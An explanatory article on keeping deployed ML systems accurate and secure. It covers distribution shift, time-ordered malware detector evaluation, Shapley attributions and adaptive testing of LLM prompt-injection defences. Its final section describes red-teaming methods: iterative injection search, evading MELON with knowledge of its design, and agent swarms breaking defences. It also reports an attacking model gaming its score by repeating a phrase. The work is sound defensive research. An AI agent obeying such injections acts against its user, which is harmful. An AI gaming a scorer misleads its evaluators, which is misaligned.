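# Keeping AI systems accurate, explainable and secure as data and attackers change

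## How deployed models meet changing data and adapting attackers

Model maintenance is the work of keeping a machine-learning system accurate, explainable and secure after its release. Developers fit a model to past examples, but the cases it handles later differ from them. Some of these differences have nothing to do with the model. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an electricity demand forecast built on past usage, temperature and humidity, which fails once the climate changes or renewable energy spreads. Other differences arise because people whose fraud or malicious software the model blocks study it and change what they send. Attackers also reword their requests to language models until one gets past the guardrails, which are filters, classifiers or rules that developers add to block unwanted inputs, outputs or actions.

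A hypothetical company's detector sorts 10,000 files a month, of which 1,000 are malicious. This example is enough to define most of the terms.

### Three ways the data can change

Write x for what the detector measures about a file and y for the correct answer, malicious or benign. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and it splits into two factors in either of two ways:

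P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) describes the mix of files, and P(y) is the share that is malicious. The detector tries to estimate P(y | x), the chance that a file with given measurements is malicious. P(x | y) describes what malicious and benign files each look like. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution behind the training data and the one behind the data the model now receives. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an inequality between these two distributions.

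To keep the arithmetic simple, let x record only whether a file is packed, meaning compressed or encrypted in a way that hides its code from a scanner. In the training month, 700 of the 2,500 packed files are malicious, as are 300 of the 7,500 unpacked files. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, classifies shifts by which factor changes, and its definitions apply directly here.

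Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the company opens an office whose staff receive many more packed files, each as likely to be malicious as before. Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. It occurs when a large criminal campaign doubles the volume of malware without changing what malware looks like. Concept drift is a change over time in P(y | x), the relation between inputs and correct answers. It occurs when malware authors give up packing and ordinary software firms adopt it to protect their code.

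| Month | Packed, malicious | Packed, benign | Unpacked, malicious | Unpacked, benign | Chance that a packed file is malicious | Chance that an unpacked file is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 700 | 1,800 | 300 | 7,200 | 28% | 4% |
| Covariate shift | 1,400 | 3,600 | 200 | 4,800 | 28% | 4% |
| Label shift | 1,400 | 1,600 | 600 | 6,400 | 47% | 9% |
| Concept drift | 250 | 2,250 | 750 | 6,750 | 10% | 10% |

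In the month of concept drift, the company still receives 2,500 packed files and 7,500 unpacked ones, so comparing only the inputs would show no change, even though packing is no longer a clue. In the label shift row, the chance that a packed file is malicious also changes, from 28% to 47%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) handles this overlap by reserving "concept shift" for cases in which P(x | y) and P(y | x) both change. Under label shift, adjusting for the new base rate corrects the estimates (in this example, by multiplying the old odds by 2.25), without any need to relearn what malware looks like. After concept drift, the old examples are misleading and only new labels can correct the estimates.

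Papers use drift terms loosely, so readers have to check what each paper means by them. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that work on data streams commonly applies "concept drift" to any change. Malware papers mostly do the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls every change in P(x) "covariate drift" and adds "pure" when P(y | x) stays fixed. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) cites a division of drift by cause, which separates previously unseen malware families from known families that their authors have repacked or developed further.

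### Counting errors

The real detector uses many measurements besides packing. Suppose it flags 900 of the 1,000 malicious files and 90 of the 9,000 benign ones. Its false-negative rate is the share of malicious files it misses, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Its false-positive rate is the share of benign files it flags, 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. Its accuracy is 98.1%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a detector that flagged nothing would score 90%.

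For that reason researchers often report F1, which ignores the benign files that pass correctly. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged files that really are malicious, here 900 out of 990) with recall (the share of malicious files flagged, here 900 out of 1,000) by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 900 / (2 × 900 + 90 + 100) = 0.90

F1 can mislead anyone tracking a model over time because it changes with the share of malicious files, even when the detector's error rates stay the same. In a quiet month with only 100 malicious files among the 10,000, the same error rates would mean 90 caught, 10 missed and 99 false alarms, and F1 would drop to 0.62. A chart of F1 over time should therefore also show the base rate and both error rates.

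Some shifts do little damage. Suppose the detector misses 13% of packed malware and 3% of unpacked malware, which gives the 10% overall. In the month of covariate shift, when far more of the malware is packed, the false-negative rate rises to 11.75%. This shift counts as harmful only if it raises the error beyond the tolerance the company chose beforehand.

### When the change is aimed at the model

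Adversarial drift is change that people cause by altering their behaviour to defeat the model. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish it from ordinary drift by its origin. Only the malicious class changes, and how it changes depends on the deployed model, because attackers study that model first and benefit only from changes that make it fail.

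Suppose malware authors learn that packing draws alerts and cut the number of packed samples from 700 to 250, while benign software doesn't change. The chance that a packed file is malicious falls from 28% to 12%, and for unpacked files it rises from 4% to 9%. Yet the share of packed files in the whole stream falls only from 25% to 20.5%, because nine in ten files are benign. A large change in attackers' behaviour can therefore cause only a small change in the stream as a whole, and an attacker who suspects that the defender monitors the stream can make that change even smaller.

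Retraining does not solve the problem, because the new model has its own errors and the attacker can look for them in the same way. In one procedure described by Sethi and Kantardzic, the attacker submits variations of a seed sample, keeps those that the model accepts as legitimate, then blends and perturbs them into a large and varied batch. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, malware developers often do something similar by hand, submitting early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revising the code until no scanner flags it. A detector that is never retrained gradually becomes less effective against them. The usual response is active learning, in which experts label selected new samples and developers retrain the detector on them.

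Retraining on the existing measurements fails if attackers learn enough about the training data to imitate benign samples perfectly. The two classes then overlap, and the defender has to find new things to measure to separate them. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that a defender should accept a model that is slightly easier to evade if the defender can still detect evasions and recover from them. Their experiments used simulated attackers, so they support the logic of the argument better than any estimate of how often this situation arises.

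### What an attacker may know and do

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but testing against one shows how bad an attack could be. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two, perhaps knowing the architecture but not the parameters. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it.

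A black-box attack is easier when the system returns a score. The attacker can change a file slightly, see the score fall from 0.91 to 0.88, keep the change and try another. If the system returns only "blocked" or "allowed", most small changes have no visible effect, and the attacker has to search along the boundary between the two answers. Hiding the scores does not prevent the attack, however. NIST also describes transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds a different model, uses full knowledge of it to find inputs that fool it, and then tries those inputs on the target.

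The most common attack is evasion, in which an attacker alters the inputs to a model in use. Altered malware must still work, which limits the changes an attacker can make. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested attacks with and without this constraint. Their black-box attack, MalGuise, reroutes a program's internal calls through added code that does nothing of consequence, so the program still runs. Their white-box attack changes, within a fixed limit, the numbers that represent a file inside the detector, but the altered numbers need not correspond to a working program. A successful white-box attack shows that the model has a weakness, but a criminal would still have to build a working file to exploit it.

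An attacker may also plant training data. This is called data poisoning, and it can degrade a model in general or install a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model misclassify any input containing it. Some poisoning attacks work even when the attacker has no control over the labels. Routine retraining increases the danger, because a company that retrains each month on files from outside gives outsiders a monthly chance to add to the training set. AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, are also exposed to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent acts against its user.

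NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack security proofs like those used in cryptography, and that researchers have begun to prove mathematical limits on common defences. Confidence in a defence therefore rests mostly on tests, and how much a test shows depends on how capable the attacker in it is.

### Explaining a single prediction

A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of one prediction. The most common way to compute the shares comes from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of the difference in profit with and without that person, taken over every possible group of colleagues. For a model, the features are the employees and the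 prediction is the profit.

Take a detector that scores files with two features, packing (1 or 0) and the number of calls a program makes to write into other programs' memory:

score = 5 + 20 × packed + 6 × calls

A quarter of all files are packed, and the average number of calls is 2, so the average score is 5 + 5 + 12 = 22. A packed file with 5 calls scores 55. To explain the 33-point difference, we start from the average score and reveal the file's features one at a time. Learning that the file is packed raises the expected score from 22 to 37, and learning the number of calls raises it from 37 to 55, so packing gets 15 points and the calls get 18. The reverse order gives the same shares because, in a linear model, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out this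 formula. The shares always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

When features interact, the credit each one seems to deserve depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a model adds 12 points only when a file is both packed and full of suspicious calls. Whichever feature is added second seems to account for all 12 points. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each feature gets 6. Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of features, which is more than a billion subsets for 30 features, so people estimate them instead, most often with SHAP software.

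These numbers depend on the comparison group. If half of all files become packed and the analyst updates the averages, the share for packing in the example falls from 15 to 10, even though the model, the file and the score of 55 are unchanged. The numbers also describe how the model calculates its score, not what causes anything in the world. Chen and colleagues warn that one variant, which fills in missing features according to their correlation with the known ones, can even give credit to a feature the model does not use directly.

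### The maintenance cycle, and three things that can fail separately

The work runs in a loop. Before release, the team tests the detector on files in the order in which they arrived, and then against an attacker who adapts to it. Once the detector is in service, correct answers come late or never, so the team monitors for harmful change without them. When monitoring raises an alarm, the team has to find out what changed, often by looking for an explanation shift, a change in the distribution of the model's feature attributions between reference data and new data. It also has to check that the attributions still describe the model. The team then decides whether to retrain and which files to label within its labelling budget, the number of new cases that experts can check in a given period. It updates the model, taking care to preserve existing capabilities and keep out poisoned data, and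 approves the release or reverses it. The loop then repeats, because attackers can study the new model.

No single measurement covers accuracy, security and explanations. Accuracy is measured on the files that happen to arrive, while security depends on how the model handles any file that somebody could build. Explanations describe which features the score depends on, and those features can change while the model's answers stay the same. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) deliberately created this situation with a classifier of networks that could recognise its target from either of two patterns. As the first pattern faded, the attributions moved to the second while the predictions held, and the predictions failed only when the second pattern went too. Attributions can also miss a failure. When they raised the background density of the networks,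 the model's coverage guarantee (a promise that its set of candidate answers contains the right one, say, 90% of the time) failed in all 30 runs, and the main attribution signal raised no alarm in any of them.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can match on every prediction-based check and still differ in their explanations and in their behaviour after a shift. It is less clear how often predictive performance and explanation quality diverge in ordinary use. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, followed an unchanged fraud detector through four successive periods and found that the two declined together. F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and the faithfulness of the explanations fell by 9%, so an accuracy check would have given warning in this case. The study measured faithfulness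 by how far the detector's score moved when typical values replaced the five top-ranked features.

The evidence that security is separate from accuracy under drift is stronger. Li and colleagues examined a malware detector designed to stay accurate under drift through monthly realignment with a few newly labelled samples. It handled drift well, but the white-box attack still succeeded every time and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time. When they trained the detector to resist either attack, it gained no protection against the other.

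## Testing a model on data in the order it arrived

Before releasing a detector, a team has to estimate how well it will do on files that nobody has written yet. The usual way of testing a machine-learning model, ten-fold cross-validation, gives a poor estimate. The developer shuffles the data, splits it into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Shuffling mixes up the dates, so a model tested on a file from March has usually trained on files from April and May.

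This matters a great deal for malware, which comes in families of programs that share code. Suppose a new family appears in June and has 200 variants by December. A random split puts about 180 of them in the training data and 20 in the test, and the model recognises the 20 because it was trained on other variants that share their code. A detector trained in May would have had no examples of the family.

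### Three rules for a sound test

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested two well-known malware detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. DREBIN is a linear model that uses features such as an app's permissions and the system functions it calls, while MaMaDroid models which functions call which others. In cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

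Those detectors and apps are old now, but the rules that Pendlebury and colleagues set out are still the standard for this kind of test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the benign and malicious files must come from the same stretch of time.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share the detector will meet in use.

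The second rule, that malware and benign apps should come from the same period, is easy to overlook. If the malware dates from 2012 and the benign apps from 2016, a model can separate them by checking for functions that Android added in between. It then appears to recognise malware when it has learned to tell how old an app is. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept the malware in time order but took the benign apps from a different period, MaMaDroid scored 0.65 instead of 0.32.

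The third rule is needed because F1 depends on the base rate. On test data that is 90% malware, a detector that flags every file has an F1 of 0.95. With that much malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 when tested in time order, so the decay barely showed. The original MaMaDroid paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware.

This rule applies only to the test data, so a developer may train on a different mix if that helps the model catch more malware. Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10% malware for Android because the estimates they found ranged from 6% to 18.8%. In a later, extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) warned against treating 10% as universal and advised testers to reassess it regularly. The right share also depends on the setting, since most files in some records of desktop software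 downloads are malicious.

### Area under time

A time-ordered test produces one score per month, which makes two detectors hard to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed a summary called area under time, or AUT. For a score f measured in N successive periods, it is

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

The AUT is the average of the midpoints between each month's score and the next month's. If F1 is 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 in four successive months, the midpoints are 0.90, 0.775 and 0.65, and the AUT is 2.325 / 3 = 0.775. A detector that scored 1 every month would have an AUT of 1.

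Over 24 months, a neural network that used DREBIN's features had the highest AUT, at 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. DREBIN was ahead for the first few months. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the model that did worst over the full period.

AUT doesn't show whether a detector's scores rose or fell over time. The same four scores in reverse order also give 0.775, as does a detector that stays at 0.775 throughout, so readers need the monthly scores as well. An AUT computed from F1 also depends on the share of malware in the test data, because F1 does.

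### Twelve years of Android apps

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of test to a much longer period. Its dataset has 1,008,381 Android apps from AndroZoo, a public archive that gathers apps from Google Play and other markets. The apps date from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which AndroZoo had no valid entries. The labels come from VirusTotal, which runs each file through dozens of antivirus engines. An app counts as benign if no engine flags it and as malware if four or more do. Haque and colleagues discarded apps with one to three detections as uncertain. They aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 benign apps a year, but recent malware was scarce, and malware makes up 37% of the dataset.

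The researchers trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a baseline test. They then tested the models, without retraining, on apps from 2016–2017 and on apps from 2018–2025. The results below are for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and did best on the baseline. F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
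|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 ± 0.2 | 1.7% ± 0.3 | 2.7% ± 0.5 |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 ± 28.2 | 50.5% ± 30.8 | 1.9% ± 1.0 |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 ± 27.3 | 64.1% ± 23.0 | 1.3% ± 1.0 |

The other three models ended up between 42 and 48. Haque and colleagues attribute the decline to concept drift, using the term broadly, as malware papers usually do. They also tracked how the models' feature attributions changed.

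False alarms became rarer as the detector got worse. A model of this kind tends to label unfamiliar files benign, and Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, found the same tendency in most tests of six other Android detectors. This failure is unpleasant for the people who run such a detector, because they see fewer false alarms while more malware gets through.

The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs and all the years in a group. The runs barely differ on the baseline, so the large values mostly reflect differences between years. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Tegegn and Rubin also found a drop between 2016 and 2017. Their six detectors, trained on 2014–2015, caught an average of 74.9% of malware in 2016 and 31.1% in 2017. Both teams took their apps from AndroZoo, so a change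 in what the archive collected could partly explain the drop.

The number of malicious apps also adds to the spread, falling from 41,648 in 2022 to 794 in 2024 and only 23 in 2025. Even if the detector had the table's average error rates for 2018–2025 in each of these years, its F1 would be 52 in 2022, 34 in 2024 and 3 in 2025. This is because false alarms from some 45,000 benign apps outnumber the correct detections when malware is scarce. Haque and colleagues averaged over years, so the 23 apps of 2025 get the same weight as the 41,648 of 2022. The share of malware missed is a better guide, although for 2025 it too is based on very few apps.

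The roughly even classes of the early years, by contrast, inflate the baseline's F1. If malware made up 10% of the data in every period, the table's error rates would give an F1 of about 88 for the baseline, 60 for 2016–2017 and 49 for 2018–2025. The decay is still severe, but about 40 points instead of 50. Haque and colleagues defend the even split by arguing that it exposes models to more malware families. That is a good reason to balance the training data, but a weaker one for balancing the test data.

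LAMDA also leaks a little information from the future, because its list of features comes from apps of all years. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a second dataset by several of the same researchers, removes this leak by building its list of static features (those that can be read without running the app) from 2013 training data alone. LightGBM trained on that year had an F1 of 91.6 on apps from 2014, 40.3 on 2016–2017 and 35.7 on 2018–2025. These scores are lower than LAMDA's, but the model also had one year of training data instead of two, so the leak may account for little of the difference.

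### What time order does not fix

Two datasets that follow TESSERACT's rules can still produce very different results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two such collections of Android apps, APIGraph and Transcendent, both covering 2014 to 2018. All five detectors tested scored consistently higher on APIGraph. The paper traced the difference to choices researchers make when assembling a dataset.

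Testing Android apps in the order they arrived requires choosing a date for each one. The creation date stored in an app's code is easy for an attacker to change, and Android's development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Another common choice is the date the app was first submitted to VirusTotal. Chow and colleagues compared this date with the upload dates of about 430,000 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023. For malware from 2023, the VirusTotal dates matched the upload dates no better than random later dates did. A test that sorts apps by such dates can put them in the wrong order while appearing chronological. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date the market published the app, because that is when users and antivirus products could first encounter it there.

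App markets cause a larger distortion. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on benign apps from Google Play and malware from other markets. When the test data had the same combination, F1 was between 0.81 and 0.94. When they swapped the markets in the test data, so that the malware came from Google Play and the benign apps from elsewhere, every detector's F1 fell below 0.1 because the detectors had learned to recognise the market. This experiment didn't use time order, but the same shortcut would also raise scores in a time-ordered test with the same mix of markets.

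The choice of training year also matters. On Transcendent, the detector MalScan had an AUT of 0.42 when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, and 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. It beat DREBIN in the second case, but DREBIN was well ahead in the other three pairs of years. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. They propose moving the training and test windows forward through the data and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT. By that measure, DREBIN scores 0.72 ± 0.06 and MalScan 0.56 ± 0.16.

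The evidence on labelling thresholds is more mixed. Requiring many antivirus engines to agree leaves out malware that is hard to recognise, so Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of two detections. Lowering the threshold from 15 to 2 reduced the AUT of the strongest detector, HCC, from 0.84 to 0.77 on data sampled as in APIGraph. On data sampled as in Transcendent, changing the threshold made no statistically clear difference over the full period.

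Chow and colleagues' own dataset, Hypercube, follows these recommendations. It covers 2021 to 2023 and uses only Google Play apps, upload dates, a threshold of two and 10% malware. Its size, 196,450 apps, comes from a statistical estimate of how many apps a representative sample needs. The five detectors score low on data sampled this way, with a mean AUT between 0.27 and 0.46. The range was 0.55 to 0.61 on data with the same number of malicious apps but far fewer benign ones, which made it 42% malware. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove a dataset is representative, and their sampling can miss rare malware families. Still, most published results use data with more obvious problems. Of the 42 Android malware datasets they surveyed, 40 went against at least three of their five recommendations. They also say that LAMDA, which uses a threshold of four and the dates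 when AndroZoo collected the apps, doesn't resolve these biases.

### Running a baseline test

A team can turn these findings into a test that it runs before every release:

1. Write down where the detector will work, what share of the files there is malicious, and which date shows when a file reached that place.
2. Collect benign and malicious files from the same source and period. Remove duplicates, including other versions of the same app. Tegegn and Rubin kept only the latest version of each.
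3. Use recent antivirus verdicts for the labels. Verdicts take about a year to settle, so treat scores on the newest files as provisional.
4. Choose a cut-off date. Build the feature list, train the model and set its alarm threshold using only files from before that date. For tuning, hold back the most recent part of the training period.
5. Freeze the model and score each later month separately. Report the number of malicious files, the share missed and the share of benign files flagged, along with F1 and the AUT.
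6. Move the cut-off date forward and repeat, then report the mean and spread over all the windows.
7. Run cross-validation on the same data too. It estimates how the model would do if nothing changed, and the gap between the two results shows how much the passage of time costs.

Step 6 takes the most computing, so a team may be tempted to skip it. Tegegn and Rubin ran their detectors on ten successive windows of AndroZoo data, each with two years for training and two for testing. The average F1 on balanced test data ranged from 65.1 in the worst window to 93.5 in the best, so a test on only one window could have been misleading.

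The test dates and the share of malware are the first things to check in another team's results, because a score means little without both. On average, the detectors in Tegegn and Rubin's study caught 74% of malware and wrongly flagged 9% of benign apps. At those rates, 89% of flagged apps would be malicious if the test set had equal numbers of each, but only 48% would be if it had nine benign apps for every malicious one. In their tests, moving from the equal mix to the nine-to-one mix lowered F1 by 19.7 points on average.

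Stable results can also be misleading, because a detector may rely on differences between its data sources that persist for years. When Tegegn and Rubin took both malware and benign apps from Google Play, the share of malware caught fell by 12.9 percentage points between the first and second test years. It fell by only 2.2 points when they took the malware from VirusShare, a malware repository, and the benign apps from AndroZoo. In that second dataset, the malicious apps averaged 7.3 megabytes and the benign ones 17.5, so even file size helped to tell them apart.

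The most revealing check is to run a deliberately crude model on the same data. Tegegn and Rubin built one that uses only the names of the packages in an app's code, not what the code does. Its F1 was only about five points below that of DREBIN, the best of the six detectors, and in one window it beat all six. They had already removed duplicates and kept to time order, and the crude model did well even when the malicious and benign apps all came from Google Play. Malware authors can easily rename a package, so a detector that barely outperforms a model based on names may have learned little that would still work if they did.

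## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

A time-ordered test shows little about how well a detector will handle files built by someone who has studied it, and the guardrails of language models have the same problem. They face prompt injections, which reach an AI agent through the material it reads, and jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the model's developer has ruled out.

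Developers often test guardrails on a fixed collection of attacks that worked against earlier models. Suppose a company trains a filter on 1,000 known injections, most of which openly tell the agent to ignore its instructions. If the filter then blocks 99% of another 1,000 from the same collection, this mostly shows that it recognises a style of writing. All 2,000 attacks are older than the filter, so nobody wrote them to exploit its weaknesses. An attacker who finds that one wording fails will try another, and may eventually write text so similar to the agent's ordinary mail that the filter can't block it without also blocking genuine mail.

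### Success depends on the number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of getting through a filter, its supplier can truthfully advertise that it blocks 99% of attacks. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That probability is about 10% for 10 attempts and more than 99% for 500.

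Real attempts are rarely independent. Some tasks are easier to attack than others, so the share of tasks broken rises more slowly with repeated attempts. If 2% of attempts succeed on half of the tasks and none succeed on the other half, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on each task break only 43% of the tasks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. Injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

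An attacker who learns from failed attempts succeeds more often than the formula predicts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model in 100 scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 13% of the scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. If every query had the same chance of success, the second figure would have been about 26%. With 100 scenarios, the difference could partly be luck, but it fits an attacker that improves as it goes. Since the formula can err in either direction, testers have to measure success at several query limits instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

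### Setting up the test

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A tester first has to state what the attacker knows. In computer security, the usual assumption is that the attacker knows the design of the defence. MELON, one of the 12 defences, shows how much this can matter. It runs an agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless dummy request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the material the agent read, so MELON raises an alarm. An automated attack given no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios on the model Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers gave the attacker a full description of MELON, the attacker found injections that took effect only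 in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The next step is to set the attacker's budget in queries, money or computing time. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search attack up to 800 queries per scenario. They set budgets high to find out whether a defence works at all, and they argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. A team protecting a small product might choose a lower budget, but it should then describe the result as protection against attackers with that budget.

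The attack itself is a loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising candidates and revises them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- a gradient method, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text;
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success;
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites earlier candidates;
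- people working by hand.

The loop has to run against the whole defence, including the model, its filters and its limits on tools, because text that gets past a filter achieves nothing if the agent ignores it. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, they therefore gave the attacker the agent's behaviour as well as the filter's verdict and confidence score. Combining several filters did not stop their attacks.

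Automatic scoring needs checking, because in one test the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. The repetition exploited a known tendency of language models, so the higher score did not measure any weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand for this reason. For agents, it helps to define success as an action, such as sending a message to a particular address, because a program can verify that without another model's judgement.

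Human testers find attacks that automated search misses. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know which model they faced or whether a defence was in place. Most individual submissions failed. For example, about 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini when the PromptGuard filter protected it.

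The final report should show the share of scenarios broken at each budget and how well the system still does its ordinary work. If the attack fails, the tester has learned only that this attacker failed with this budget.

### How the twelve defences fared

The results below are for seven of the defences, protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. Utility measures how well the agent does its ordinary tasks. The median excludes scenarios where the search never found a successful attack.

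| Defence | Utility | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

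MELON and PIGuard stopped every attempt by the fixed attack. Spotlighting marks off some of the text so that the model can tell which parts to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both barely slowed the adaptive attacker's search. PIGuard, a filter, did best against the search, but it also cut the agent's utility almost in half. A filter that blocks more will usually stop more attacks, so reporting the attack success rate without the utility figure can make an overcautious filter look strong.

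The other five defences did no better. Attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, 98% of the time against RPO and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign. StruQ, Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign all train the model on examples of attacks, and the attacker found attacks unlike those examples. Data Sentinel hides a secret test inside the prompt, but the attacker still switched the model to another task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

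People did better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because hundreds of them could try each scenario, whereas the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

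The search succeeded in only 47% to 81% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would raise these figures, but they did not test this. They also left out defences that make the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted material. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. These defences suit only some tasks, but without them the study does not show that every kind of defence can be broken.

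### Later tests

In other tests, adaptive attacks also succeeded more often than fixed ones, but the size of the gap varied. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had already broken eight injection defences in early 2025, with success rates above 50% for each. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured a smaller gap on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaging the success rates of the most successful attack against each defence gave 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. A defence can therefore fail an adaptive test and still stop many of the attacks.

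Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from a public human competition now succeed against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. Their own attacker, a swarm of 16 AI agents that share notes and copy each other's best results, still succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. The swarm tried to make the model call a harmless but unrelated tool, so that the model couldn't pass the test merely by recognising a crime.

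A test should also let the attacker use what it learned in earlier scenarios. Starting with no stored strategies, the swarm broke 65% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries. When Kurakin and colleagues let it record the strategies that worked and reuse them in later scenarios, it broke 95%.

Google had switched off the safety classifiers and other protections around its models for these tests, so the results describe the models alone. A smaller test left the protections on and used an attacker based on the open model GLM-5.3 against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Within 25 queries, the attacker succeeded in 6 of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used. The earlier search had succeeded in at least half of them within 13 queries against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is rough because the attackers differ, but the improvement is large.

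Defences outside the model have held up best so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that evolved its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits this task because the developer knows in advance which secrets it must block.

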